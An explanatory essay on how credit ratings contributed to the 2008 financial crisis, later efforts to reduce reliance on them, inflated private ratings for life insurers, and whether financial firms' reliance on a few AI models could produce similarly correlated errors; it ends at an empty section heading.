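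Lehman still had high short-term ratings when it failed, so a downgrade did not start the run on money market funds. Ratings mattered earlier, when they determined which debts the funds could own. Funds that chose from the same list of highly rated issuers were likely to own similar debts, and their investors knew it.

### Did capital rules force sales?

Merrill, Nadauld and colleagues write in *Why did financial institutions sell RMBS at fire sale prices* that, before 2012, the evidence that regulation had forced firms to sell consisted of many examples but nothing systematic. There was also good reason to doubt this explanation, because an institution that owns many kinds of assets can raise cash by selling government bonds, which always have buyers, and keep its mortgage securities until prices recover.

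Merrill, Nadauld and colleagues (2012), in *Did Capital Requirements and Fair Value Accounting Spark Fire Sales*, argue that capital and accounting rules together can make it better for a firm short of capital to sell its mortgage securities than its government bonds. Selling government bonds frees little capital, because the firm needs hardly any to hold them.

Suppose an insurer owns a downgraded security with a face value of $100. The security would sell for $60 in a calm market but only $55 in a hurry, and the insurer must hold capital equal to 20% of the security's value in its accounts. If the accounts already show the security at $60, selling it for $55 costs the insurer $5 of capital but reduces the capital it must hold by $12, so an insurer close to its minimum is $7 better off. If the accounts still show $100, the sale costs $45 and reduces the requirement by only $20, so the insurer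 should keep the security.

Merrill and colleagues tested this using 5,014 repeat transactions in mortgage securities by insurance companies between 2006 and 2009. Weak insurers might have owned worse securities than strong ones, so the researchers looked at insurers that had become short of capital because of operating losses unrelated to the quality of their mortgage securities. Those that also had to record falls in market value sold comparable securities at much lower prices than other insurers did.

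This is good evidence that the rules caused some sales at prices below what the securities were worth. But it concerns insurers, and the largest losses were at banks. It also cannot show how much of the overall fall in prices came from forced sales and how much from bad news about mortgages.

### How much AAA mortgage securities lost

Downgrades were far more common than failures to pay. Moody's eventually downgraded about 80% of the mortgage tranches it had rated Aaa in 2006, but under 10% became impaired. A senior tranche can lose its top grade because the junior tranches beneath it have shrunk, and still pay its investors in full. By contrast, over 80% of the CDO tranches Moody's had rated Aaa became impaired.

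Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, collected payment records for 143,232 mortgage securities that had no government backing and added up investors' actual losses through the end of 2013 on those issued up to 2008. AAA securities lost 2.3% on average, and those backed by subprime loans lost only 0.42%.

The table below uses their figures to compare losses on each type of loan with the protection beneath the AAA tranches. Alt-A loans fall between prime and subprime, often because the borrower's documents were incomplete.

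| Type of loan | Share of securities rated below AAA | Loss on all securities | Loss on AAA securities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prime | 5% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Alt-A | 9% | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| Subprime | 18% | 10.0% | 0.4% |

Subprime and Alt-A securities suffered similar losses overall, but subprime deals had about twice as much protection for their AAA tranches. On average, the lower tranches in subprime deals could absorb the losses, while those in Alt-A deals were too small to do so. The agencies' worst mistakes on AAA mortgage securities were therefore in Alt-A, which the public blamed less than subprime.

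Ospina and Uhlig conclude that AAA securities "did ok" and that their findings call the usual account of the crisis into question. They are judging the losses against that account, and they accept that the losses were far too high for the grade. AAA securities lost 2.3% on average, some 400 times the 0.0055% expected loss that Moody's allowed an Aaa security over ten years. A severe crisis should produce more than the expected loss, which is an average over many possible futures, but 2.3% is closer to what Moody's table implies for a BBB security. AAA securities issued from 2006 to 2008 lost 4.8%.

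AA securities lost 33% on average, far more than AAA securities, although the 2001 US rule had required no more capital for AA than for AAA.

The final losses might also have been higher without the rescues and low interest rates that followed the crisis. Ospina and Uhlig note that they can judge the ratings only by the one history that took place.

### Where the CDO losses fell

Ospina and Uhlig left CDOs out of their study, arguing that CDO losses only redistribute losses on the mortgage securities inside them. This is right as accounting, but the redistribution was large. The junior tranches that protected owners of AAA subprime securities were the collateral for other investors' AAA CDOs. BBB mortgage securities issued from 2006 to 2008 lost 67% on average, so a CDO that held only those securities would have had $33 left of every $100, less than half of what it typically owed its AAA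 investors.

Cordell, Huang and Williams, in *Collateral damage*, identified 727 CDOs of this general type, issued between 1999 and 2007 and worth $641 billion. They estimated that write-downs would reach $420 billion, or 65% of the original value. This implies that AAA tranches, which typically made up 70% to 85% of a deal, lost at least half their value on average, even if every junior tranche lost everything.

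The $420 billion is more than the $314 billion that Ospina and Uhlig estimate was lost on all the mortgage securities they studied, partly because CDOs owned tranches of other CDOs, so the same loss could be counted twice. Many CDOs also contained credit default swaps on mortgage securities instead of the securities themselves. Bankers could write any number of swaps on one bond, and Cordell and colleagues calculate that swaps turned $64 billion of BBB subprime bonds into $140 billion of CDO assets. The swaps did not destroy wealth directly, because whenever a CDO lost on one, the other side gained. But they let many more investors bet on the same few bonds, and the investors who lost included some of the world's largest financial firms.

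Benmelech and Dlugosz list $520 billion of write-downs by financial institutions around the world, mostly up to late 2008. CDOs built from mortgage and similar securities accounted for $218 billion (42%), and mortgage securities held directly accounted for $85 billion (16%). Citigroup wrote off $34.1 billion on these CDOs, AIG $33.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion.

These write-downs partly reflect the low prices of the time. McDonald and Paulson report that the CDOs that AIG had insured and the government then bought had lost 12% of their original value by October 2014, though about a third of the principal was still outstanding. At the end of 2005, AIG decided to stop insuring such CDOs, so it avoided many of the worst ones. The losses on the CDOs it insured were therefore probably smaller than those on CDOs from 2006 and 2007, for which Cordell and colleagues' estimate is a better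 guide.

### The verdicts of the official inquiries

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission split largely along party lines. Its majority, six of the ten members, called the rating agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown" and wrote that the crisis could not have happened without them. The majority also wrote that the downgrades of 2007 and 2008 ["wreaked havoc across markets and firms"](#). According to Insurance Journal (2011), the Senate subcommittee called inaccurate AAA ratings a key cause of the crisis and the mass downgrades its "immediate trigger".

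The majority mainly argues that generous ratings allowed bankers to sell far more mortgage securities and CDOs than they otherwise could have, whereas the subcommittee's point about a trigger concerns what happened when the agencies corrected the ratings. S&P answered only the second claim. In a statement quoted in HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*, it said its downgrades had reflected the deterioration in credit quality and "were not a cause of it". S&P was right about the mortgages, since borrowers did not stop paying because of a downgrade, but wrong about the collateral calls and forced sales, which depended on the grades themselves.

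The claim about generous ratings is easier to defend, because banks and funds could not have bought the same securities on the same terms without high grades. But the crisis also required many other things. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's six general conclusions concern problems such as weak supervision, poor management and excessive borrowing. The Commission gives the rating agencies a separate conclusion only in a later list of specific failures, alongside careless mortgage lending and unregulated derivatives.

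Three of the four dissenting members, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, listed ten causes, beginning with a worldwide credit bubble. One of the ten included both mistaken ratings and buyers' failure to look beyond them. The three pointed out that several European countries also had housing bubbles and bank failures, despite different mortgage markets and regulators. This weakens the case that American mortgage ratings were the main cause everywhere, although some European banks, including UBS, lost heavily on American CDOs.

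The same dissent distinguishes contagion, in which one firm's failure damages the firms it owes money to, from a common shock, in which unconnected firms fail together because they made similar bets on housing. Shared ratings help explain the common shock. Two banks that never traded with each other could both own CDOs because the same agency had rated those CDOs AAA.

Peter Wallison, the fourth dissenter, blamed government housing policy for encouraging millions of risky loans. The majority replied that securities guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had kept their value, and that loans the two companies had bought or guaranteed defaulted far less often than other securitized loans to borrowers with similar credit scores.

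### A run on short-term lending

The economist Gary Gorton, who had helped AIG build its CDO model, argues that the crisis was essentially a bank run. The lenders who withdrew their money in 2007 and 2008 were firms and funds that had lent through repo and commercial paper, rather than depositors as in older panics. Gorton compares the panic to a food scare in which shoppers hear that some beef is contaminated, but not which beef, so they stop buying beef altogether.

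The losses on AAA mortgage securities fit this view, because they seem too small to have caused such a crisis directly. By McDonald and Paulson's count, Citigroup had $475 billion of exposure to real estate and $114 billion of equity at the end of 2007. A 2.3% loss on that exposure would have cost it about a tenth of its equity. A 24% fall in market value would have wiped out all of its equity if Citigroup had been forced to record the fall in full.

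Prices of mortgage securities fell by more than the eventual losses on them. In December 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York bought AIG's remaining mortgage securities for about half their face value. By October 2014 the securities had lost only 5.1% of their original value, and the Fed had made a profit on them. The economists Stanton and Wallace, whom Ospina and Uhlig cite, found that prices in the AAA index during the crisis were lower than any reasonable forecast of mortgage defaults could justify.

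But panic does not explain everything. AIG's executives had insisted that its mortgage investments were "money good", meaning they would eventually pay in full. McDonald and Paulson reject this because 36% of the mortgage securities and 59% of the CDOs that the government bought had suffered losses by 2014. Short-term lenders had good reason to doubt AIG, even if the prices that worried them were too low. Gorton also has a stake in the question because of his role at AIG, though the price evidence does not depend on him.

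The run also depended partly on ratings. A repo lender that could withdraw at any time had little reason to study thousands of home loans, and an AAA grade let it lend without doing so. Once lenders doubted the grade, they had no analysis of their own to tell the sound AAA securities from the bad ones. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Chernenko and colleagues found, in another study that Ospina and Uhlig cite, that insurers and mutual funds did distinguish between them.

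### Which part of the ratings explanation survives

More accurate ratings of ordinary subprime AAA securities would have saved their owners little money, since these securities lost only about $4 billion on $980 billion. Accurate ratings could have saved more on Alt-A, where AAA securities lost $79 billion, but that loss was spread over $1.2 trillion of securities and many owners.

Accurate CDO ratings would have made a much larger difference. Without CDOs to buy the BBB tranches, lenders would have found it harder to finance new subprime loans. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch, UBS and AIG would also have had less reason to treat tens of billions of dollars of CDO tranches as nearly risk-free.

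Without rating-based capital rules, banks would have had less reason to accumulate AAA securities, and insurers short of capital would have had less reason to sell downgraded securities at low prices. Removing the rating triggers from AIG's contracts would have spared it up to $8.6 billion in collateral demands on its worst day, but would not have prevented the withdrawals from its securities lending program.

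Nobody can assign ratings a fixed percentage of the blame, because mistaken ratings, heavy short-term borrowing and shared reliance on the same ratings made each other's effects worse. A mistaken CDO rating did the most damage at a firm that had borrowed heavily for short periods, and short-term lenders were most likely to stop lending when other firms had relied on the same rating. A firm with long-term funding and plenty of capital could have taken the same losses on the same CDOs and survived.

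## What happened when governments tried to reduce reliance on ratings

In October 2010 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which large economies coordinate financial regulation, asked governments to end "mechanistic" reliance on the ratings of credit rating agencies (CRAs). Reliance is mechanistic when an institution acts on the grade alone, for example in deciding whether to buy a bond or demand more collateral. The FSB's *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010) said that writing ratings into law had encouraged firms to act alike and weakened their own ability to judge credit.

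The FSB still wanted firms to use ratings as one input. Large banks were to assess the credit risk of everything they held, while smaller banks could concentrate on holdings big enough to cause them serious losses. Derivatives contracts were no longer to include terms that triggered large collateral calls after a downgrade, as AIG's had. Supervisors could cap the share of a bank's portfolio that depended on ratings alone, or require more capital for assets the bank had not assessed itself. But the FSB told regulators to remove a rating from a rule only once they had a safe replacement, and replacements proved hard to find.

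### What the Dodd-Frank Act removed

Three months earlier, in July 2010, the US Congress had passed the Dodd-Frank Act. Section 939A required federal agencies to replace credit ratings in their regulations with other standards of creditworthiness. The table shows three of the changes.

| Who the rule covers | Old test | New test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banks buying bonds | An investment-grade rating | The bank judges that the issuer has "adequate capacity" to pay |
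| Money market funds | 97% of holdings in the top short-term grade | The fund's board finds that each security carries minimal credit risk |
| Broker-dealers calculating capital | Smaller haircuts for well-rated bonds | Smaller haircuts for bonds the firm judges to have minimal credit risk |

Partnoy considers the bank rule the best example of successful reform, because regulators explained how to comply with it. Under their guidance, a bank should investigate a large or complex security more thoroughly than a small, simple one. It may consult ratings and buy outside analysis, but it has to document other evidence and make the final decision itself.

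Section 939A left many other uses of ratings in place. Federal law still required investment-grade ratings from two agencies for some highway loans. In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission adopted a new rule with a cut-off at S&P's BBB-. The mandate did not apply to state law, foreign regulation or private contracts.

Partnoy found that states, counties, universities and pension funds kept relying mechanically on ratings. Los Angeles County's 2016 investment policy, for example, had a detailed schedule of minimum ratings. In late 2015 CalPERS, California's large public pension fund, limited the outside agencies it accepted to Moody's, S&P and Fitch, and required its bond portfolio to average a single-A grade. Much of this evidence comes from written policies, which show the lowest grade an institution will accept but not how much further analysis it does. Still, they show that a downgrade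 could force many institutions to act at once, whatever their analysts thought.

Congress also tried to hold the agencies accountable for their mistakes by repealing NRSROs' exemption from liability as experts. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings in the official documents for new securities. SEC rules required issuers of asset-backed securities to disclose those ratings, so new sales stalled until the SEC waived the requirement. Partnoy calls this an end run around the law. The episode also shows how much the market still depended on the agencies, since they could block a reform by withholding their ratings.

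Ratings may even have become less useful after the Act. Partnoy cites a study by Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, who found that agencies issued lower ratings and more false warnings, and that investors learned less from their downgrades. Partnoy doubts one possible explanation, which is that closer regulation made the agencies too cautious.

### Slower progress in Europe and elsewhere

A 2013 European Union regulation required financial firms to make their own credit assessments. It also set a deadline of January 1, 2020 for deleting every regulatory use of ratings from EU law, provided that the EU had found alternatives by then. In 2016 the European Commission concluded that nothing could yet replace ratings entirely, and EU capital rules for banks and insurers still use them.

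The FSB (2014) reviewed its members' progress and described the American and European reforms as the most comprehensive. Very few other countries had proposed an alternative standard of creditworthiness, and almost all central banks still used ratings in some way, often to decide which collateral to accept. Every pension fund in an OECD survey that the FSB cites used ratings, and over 90% had formal guidelines telling them to. The funds said the main obstacle to change was the lack of a suitable alternative.

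Some countries found partial substitutes. French banks could use grades from France's central bank to calculate their capital requirements for loans to companies. This removed the fee that ties an agency to its client, but banks that all used the central bank's grades would still share its errors.

### Why institutions kept using ratings

Removing ratings from the rules did not make independent analysis cheaper, so it was still not worthwhile for a fund with a small holding. A regulator can require the analysis anyway, but a small fund will probably buy it from an outside firm, and many small funds may choose the same firm.

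Ratings also provide a shared standard, which a firm's own analysis cannot. Phenomenal World's *Rating Sovereigns* (2022) argues that large investors no longer need the agencies for information and instead use ratings as a "common language of credit risk". A pension fund that wants to limit the risks a hired manager takes can't define the limit by the manager's own opinion, because the manager could then approve anything. Two banks that trade with each other daily likewise need a standard for collateral that neither controls.

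A rating used in a contract or rule has to be acceptable to both sides, and it can be useful even if it is not very accurate. Most of these contracts and rules required at least two ratings and named the big three agencies, so a more accurate newcomer would have struggled to replace them.

The same arrangement can force many investors to sell together. Ireland lost its AAA rating in 2009, and by mid-2011 Moody's had cut the country's rating by ten steps, to just below investment grade. After the panic passed, the rating regained about half of those steps. Phenomenal World argues that the downgrades had fed the panic by forcing investors to sell or to post more collateral.

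Partnoy recommends market prices as an alternative to ratings. He and two co-authors had found that credit default swap prices reflected new information much faster than ratings did. But if every fund has to sell a bond when the cost of insuring it passes a certain level, they will all sell on the same day, and the sales may push the cost higher still. For this reason, the FSB warned governments against replacing ratings with a small number of other measures.

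### Banks' own models

A bank's own risk model would seem to be the most independent substitute for ratings. In 2010 the FSB wanted supervisors to encourage large banks to use such models to calculate their capital requirements, but warned that banks might grade their own assets too generously.

Under the Basel II formula, the capital required for a loan depends heavily on the bank's estimate of the borrower's chance of default. For example, a bank might have $100 million of corporate loans that run for two and a half years and would lose 45% of their value in a default. It needs about $7.4 million of capital if it estimates a 1% chance of default per year, but about $5.6 million if it estimates 0.5%.

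A supervisor would find it hard to prove that the lower estimate is wrong. Suppose the bank has 200 such loans, each defaults independently, and the true annual default rate is 1%. The bank would average two defaults a year, but in any given year there is about a 40% chance of one or none. A year with a single default would match the bank's 0.5% estimate exactly.

In *Market Knows Best*, Drexler and Polacek (2026) cite two studies of how banks behave under rules like these. In one, Behn, Haselmann and Vig used data on individual German loans to study the introduction of model-based capital requirements. They found that banks systematically underreported risk, and that the banks with the most to gain underreported it most.

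Plosser and Santos compared the risk estimates of American banks that had jointly made a loan to the same borrower, an arrangement called a syndicate. Because the banks were assessing the same loan, loan quality could not explain why their estimates differed. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, especially on large, risky and opaque loans. These banks' estimates were also less closely related to the loans' interest rates, which suggests that they contained less information.

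These banks did their own analysis, but the same incentive biased their estimates in the same direction, so averaging them would not have removed the bias. The FSB also noted in its review that the Basel Committee had found large differences in how banks calculated capital, only some of which came from real differences in risk. The FSB concluded that greater use of internal models was not in itself an alternative to ratings, particularly at banks with poor models.

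### One modeller for every insurer

American insurance regulators tried a different substitute for ratings. In 2009 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) stopped using ratings to set capital requirements for securities backed by home loans and hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate the losses on each security. A year later it hired another investment firm, BlackRock, to do the same for securities backed by commercial property.

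The new rule based an insurer's capital requirement on the difference between the modeller's estimate and the value of the security in the insurer's accounts. Suppose the modeller expects a security with a face value of $100 to repay $70. An insurer that has already written it down to $65 would lose nothing more, so it gets the lowest capital requirement. An insurer that still records it at $95 would lose $25, so it has to hold much more capital.

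One advantage of this system was that regulators chose the modeller, so issuers could not shop for a generous one. Insurers also faced less pressure to sell mortgage securities after a downgrade, because the downgrade no longer raised their capital requirement. The economists Becker, Opp and Saidi found that after the change insurers were much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded bonds.

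But Becker, Opp and Saidi also found that the reform had removed the capital that insurers held against unexpected losses on these securities. The new requirement covered only the average loss, although capital is supposed to protect an insurer when losses are worse than average. Insurers then bought more of the new high-yielding mortgage securities and crowded out other investors.

The reform also left a single firm to assess each type of security. If PIMCO's model was too optimistic about house prices, every insurer that owned securities backed by home loans would hold too little capital at the same time. The loss of independence may have been small, because the three agencies had tended to be wrong together. The change gave insurers no new reason to analyse the securities themselves.

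### More agencies, and a market for private ratings

Governments also hoped that new agencies would challenge the big three. In 2012 Moody's, S&P and Fitch still accounted for 96% of all ratings, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P, Moody's and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market* (2012). In more recent SEC figures quoted by the smaller agency Egan-Jones, S&P accounted for 50% of 2.11 million ratings and Moody's for 31.7%.

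Competitors have gained more ground in asset-backed securities, where the big three's share fell from 91% in 2012 to 60% in 2020. This change is hard to see in the overall share because most ratings are of government bonds, and the big three issued 99% of those in 2020.

Competition does not necessarily make ratings better. Becker and Milbourn found that corporate ratings became more generous as Fitch grew, which suggests that a new agency can win business by being lenient. American life insurers have recently provided another test. They now make heavy use of private letter ratings, which an agency discloses only to whoever pays for them, and most of these come from Egan-Jones, Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) and Morningstar DBRS.

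The growth of private ratings followed a reform meant to make capital requirements more accurate. The NAIC had sorted bonds into six categories, and the top one treated AAA and A- bonds alike. Like the 2001 bank rule, this rewarded insurers for buying the riskiest bonds in each category. The NAIC proposed a finer scale in 2017, and a 20-step system took effect at the end of 2021. The new system matched capital to risk more closely, but raising a bond's grade by a single step could then save an insurer money.

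Life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew about tenfold over this period, to $478 billion in 2025. Insurers say they use private ratings to keep sensitive information confidential. If that were the reason, insurers whose capital requirements would rise sharply under the new system should have used private ratings about as much as insurers it would affect less. Drexler and Polacek, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found that the insurers facing larger increases turned to private ratings more, and that the large ones among them began to do so as early as 2018, before the new requirements took effect.

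Drexler and Polacek then checked whether the private ratings were too high. Between 2020 and 2025, privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default than comparable bonds with public ratings, equivalent to about one step on the rating scale. Among investment-grade bonds alone, the gap was 1.3 percentage points, or about three steps.

Insurers also earned 1.26 percentage points more interest on new purchases with private ratings than on those with public ones. Part of the difference compensated them for the difficulty of selling the bonds, which ratings are not supposed to measure. Treating the whole difference as hidden default risk would therefore exaggerate how inflated the private ratings were.

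Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School reached a similar result in June 2026. They found that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated ones with the same grade, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*. This would make private ratings two to three steps too high, so a private BBB would carry about the same risk as a public BB+ or BB, for which an insurer has to hold more than twice as much capital.

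The researchers estimate that accurate ratings would require insurers to hold about $4.5 billion more capital. That is under 1% of the $481 billion of privately rated assets they counted, which does not suggest that the whole industry is close to failure. But some insurers linked to investment firms have private ratings on more than 20% of their rated credit portfolios, compared with about 12% across the industry. The losses were measured in fairly calm years, and a recession could show a larger or smaller gap.

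The agencies reject the study. Morningstar says it contains "egregious errors" and treats all rating firms as alike. The data do not show which agency rated the assets that suffered losses, so they can't be used to determine whether the problem is general or comes from one lenient firm. Private Equity Wire reports that Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), responding for KBRA, argued that the study's main conclusions depend on assumptions that go beyond its data.

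The larger agencies have an interest in this dispute too. In December 2024 Fitch published a report accusing smaller agencies of inflating private ratings. KBRA replied that Fitch was itself trying to enter the market and had used data from an NAIC study that the NAIC had already retracted. That study compared private ratings on 109 securities with grades from the NAIC's own staff and found that the private ratings were three steps higher on average. The NAIC withdrew it for further editing after the industry objected, and had not published a new version by June 2026.

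Outside the United States, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, have raised the same concern. Their paper on life insurers, Aquilina, Garavito and colleagues' *The transformation of the life insurance industry* (2025), warned that ratings of private loans may be systematically inflated and that the risk of fire sales is growing, according to Harris and Healy's *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings* (2025). The paper gives its authors' views rather than the bank's official position. The EU's markets regulator has also opened a consultation on private ratings, according to Private Equity Wire's *ESMA reviews use of private credit ratings amid growing regulatory scrutiny*.

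American regulators have responded by checking the ratings more closely. Since 2022 insurers have had to give the NAIC the agency's written reasons for each private rating. Since 2024 a bond without them has counted as CCC, so an insurer must hold $23.8 million of capital against a $100 million holding, compared with about $1.5 million if the bond were rated BBB. The NAIC has also given its staff the power to challenge individual ratings. Drexler and Polacek date this power from January 2026, though KBRA reported that its introduction had been delayed. Another proposal could bar agencies whose ratings are persistently poor.

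Egan-Jones applied to regain its official recognition for rating government debt and asset-backed securities, which it had lost more than a decade earlier. In March 2026 the SEC expressed doubts about the firm's finances and management and questioned whether it had the resources to rate reliably, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026). The SEC issued its decision on August 12, and Egan-Jones (2026) responded by outlining a "path to registration", which suggests that the SEC had not approved the application.

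In older markets, agencies paid by investors were often stricter than agencies paid by issuers, because investors wanted to know the risk. An insurer that pays for a private rating may instead want a high grade that lowers its capital requirement. The extra interest on these bonds suggests that insurers recognized at least some of the additional risk, while many buyers of AAA mortgage securities before 2008 apparently did not recognize the risk in theirs. Better analysis would help an insurer that wants a high grade understand what it owns, but the insurer would still have a reason to seek a generous rating.

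## Whether AI advisers share the same errors

AI advisers could repeat the rating agencies' failure if many institutions rely on a few models and those models tend to be wrong together.

Gary Gensler warned of this several times while he chaired the SEC, and he had already written about the problem at MIT with Lily Bailey. In July 2023 he said that a few dominant AI platforms could threaten financial stability (Fortune, 2023). His speech *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law* (Gensler, 2024) began with the film *Her*, whose hero learns that his virtual assistant is also talking with 8,316 others. Gensler asked his audience to imagine 8,316 financial institutions relying on one base model (Columbia Law School, 2024). A base model, or foundation model, is a large general-purpose model on which other companies build their own products. He expected thousands of firms to build on a handful of these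 models and to make similar decisions because they received similar signals.

He gave cost as the reason: "A smaller asset manager can't build the big models" (Landymore, *SEC Chair Warns AI "Herding" Could Drive Markets "Off an Inadvertent Cliff"*). Credit ratings had appealed to investors for a similar reason.

Gensler called the danger "herding", which economists usually use to describe people copying one another, but two banks that consult the same model can make the same mistake without copying each other.

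### How few suppliers there are

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, covers 628 organizations in 151 jurisdictions, including 352 financial firms and 130 regulators. Among the firms, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's, 35% used Anthropic's and 15% used DeepSeek's. These shares add up to 183%, so the average firm used nearly two of the four suppliers. OpenAI was also the most common supplier among regulators, at 48%. A bank and its supervisor may therefore consult the same model, much as both once relied on the same ratings.

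OpenAI's 76% covers a wider range of uses than the 96% of rated tranches in CDO portfolios that S&P and Moody's had each graded in 2007. A rating was always a judgment about credit, while a firm counts as an OpenAI customer even if it only uses the model to write software. The most common uses of AI in the survey were internal, such as automating processes (79%) and software engineering (75%). About 54% of firms were at least piloting AI for modelling credit risk, the use closest to what the agencies did, though some of that work probably uses older statistical methods instead of language models.

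Large banks have also been spreading their AI use across more suppliers. Banking Exchange's *Banks Reduce Reliance on OpenAI Models, Analysis Reveals* cites a finding by the research firm Evident that OpenAI's share of the AI uses disclosed by the world's largest banks fell from roughly half to about a third by the end of 2025, while Anthropic and Google gained. If uses were spread evenly across banks, the chance that two randomly chosen uses both depended on OpenAI would have fallen from about one in four to one in nine. This makes shared errors less likely only if the other companies' models make different mistakes.

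The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) found concentration at several stages of AI production, especially in specialized chips and cloud computing. Building their own model would be so expensive for most financial institutions that they often have to choose between a leading supplier's model and no generative AI at all. Models that anyone can download and adapt may weaken the leading suppliers' position.

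In October 2025 the Board still saw little use of generative AI in critical functions. In autumn 2026 Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said that nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks used generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Most firms still limit what AI may decide, and only 5% of asset managers let it make investment recommendations or trades with full or partial autonomy. The rest may still follow AI's advice closely, as many investment committees followed ratings.

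Regulators know much less about whether AI makes firms act alike than about how widely firms use it. When the Financial Stability Board surveyed authorities in 19 jurisdictions, most collected data on AI adoption, but few collected any on market correlations linked to AI. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), a study for the ECB, calls for better data. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study also warns that a common technology can expose institutions to the same risks even if they use it for different tasks.

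### Losing the service and trusting the judgment

Many warnings about AI suppliers concern outages. FStech's *AI is making big banks dependent on tech firms, Moody's says* describes an August 2026 warning from Moody's that banks were becoming dependent on a few technology companies. Moody's said an outage at one company could quickly affect many customers, and that the leading suppliers could eventually raise their prices.

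Two months earlier, Europe had suddenly lost access to two advanced models. Lagarde said a US export-control directive on the models had led their supplier to suspend access. Europeans regained access to the general-use model within weeks, but only organizations vetted by the US administration could use the other.

The rating agencies kept publishing grades before 2008, and the danger was that people trusted them. A bank that relies on an AI supplier could face a similar danger. If the supplier's model underestimates the risk of a certain type of loan, the bank may go on making those loans for years, whereas it would notice an outage within minutes.

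The ECB has warned of both problems. Central Banking's *ECB warns against AI market concentration in financial services* reports the ECB's concern that depending on a few suppliers could make the financial system's operations more fragile. Finance Magnates' *ECB Sounds the Alarm on AI in Finance* reports its concern that institutions using a few suppliers to choose investments could systematically distort supply and demand. Existing rules mostly address the first concern. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act covers the risks of outside technology suppliers, and British regulators can directly oversee suppliers whose disruption could affect many institutions, according to Raconteur.

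A working paper cited by the Financial Stability Board suggests that the two kinds of dependence already overlap. In it, Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that trading volume and price volatility were associated with ChatGPT outages. Investors apparently consulted ChatGPT while trading, but this doesn't show that it led them all to make the same trades.

A second AI supplier, like a second credit rating, protects a bank against bad advice only if its errors differ from the first one's. It is still a good defence against outages. If two services are each down 1% of the time, independently, a bank that can switch between them loses both for less than an hour a year.

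### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors on two public leaderboards, which rank models by their answers to the same multiple-choice questions. The study counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer, using only questions that both got wrong, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right.

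| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement if wrong answers were random | Actual agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Each Helm question had three wrong answers, so two models that both picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time. HuggingFace questions usually had nine wrong answers, which lowers that rate to one in nine. Almost every pair of models agreed on wrong answers more often than chance.

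Using a different company's model reduced shared errors only slightly on Helm. When two models of average accuracy both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if they came from different companies and 62% if they came from the same one. The effect was larger on HuggingFace, where having the same developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and having the same architecture raised it by about 8.

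Accuracy mattered more on Helm. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both were wrong. An institution that picks the best available model and checks it against the best model from another company may therefore be choosing two advisers with especially similar errors.

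One pair of models, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, made almost identical errors. Both were wrong on the same 22% or so of the questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. A customer who bought both for safety would have gained almost nothing, and could not have known this from the companies' names.

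Random guessing is too low a standard of comparison for these figures, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who don't know Australia's capital are much more likely to say Sydney than Perth, and two people who both say Sydney may not have learned it from the same source. The leaderboards include no human answers that would show how much of the agreement between models comes from tempting wrong answers.

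The agreement rate also doesn't measure how often both models are wrong. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on the same 30% of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those, while two strong models are both wrong on the same 8% and give the same wrong answer on three quarters of those. The strong pair then gives the same wrong answer on 6% of all questions, compared with 15% for the weak pair. The second strong model is a poorer check on the first, but institutions using the strong pair would share fewer mistakes.

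### When one model checks another, or many screen the same people

Shared errors make it harder to use one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others' answers, it scored less accurate models too highly, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The overscoring was often especially large for models from the same company. CDO analysts made a similar mistake when they accepted their own agency's earlier mortgage ratings unchanged.

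Kim and colleagues also tested a task that called for judgment, in which twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers compared a sample of the ratings with their own. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Under the formula for the effective number of judges, two such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more equally correlated models cannot raise the total above about 1.5.

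The real correlation may be lower, because Kim and colleagues treated the human ratings as correct. Whenever a human misjudged a résumé, every model that judged it correctly appeared to make the same error.

In a simulated job market, each of 20 employers interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would have had no interview. If they had all used one model with one fixed ranking, 75% would have had none. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% had none, the share expected if five or six employers ranked at random. Some of these applicants may have been poorly suited to the job, and good judges would also have rejected them.

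### Newer models and false signs of shared error

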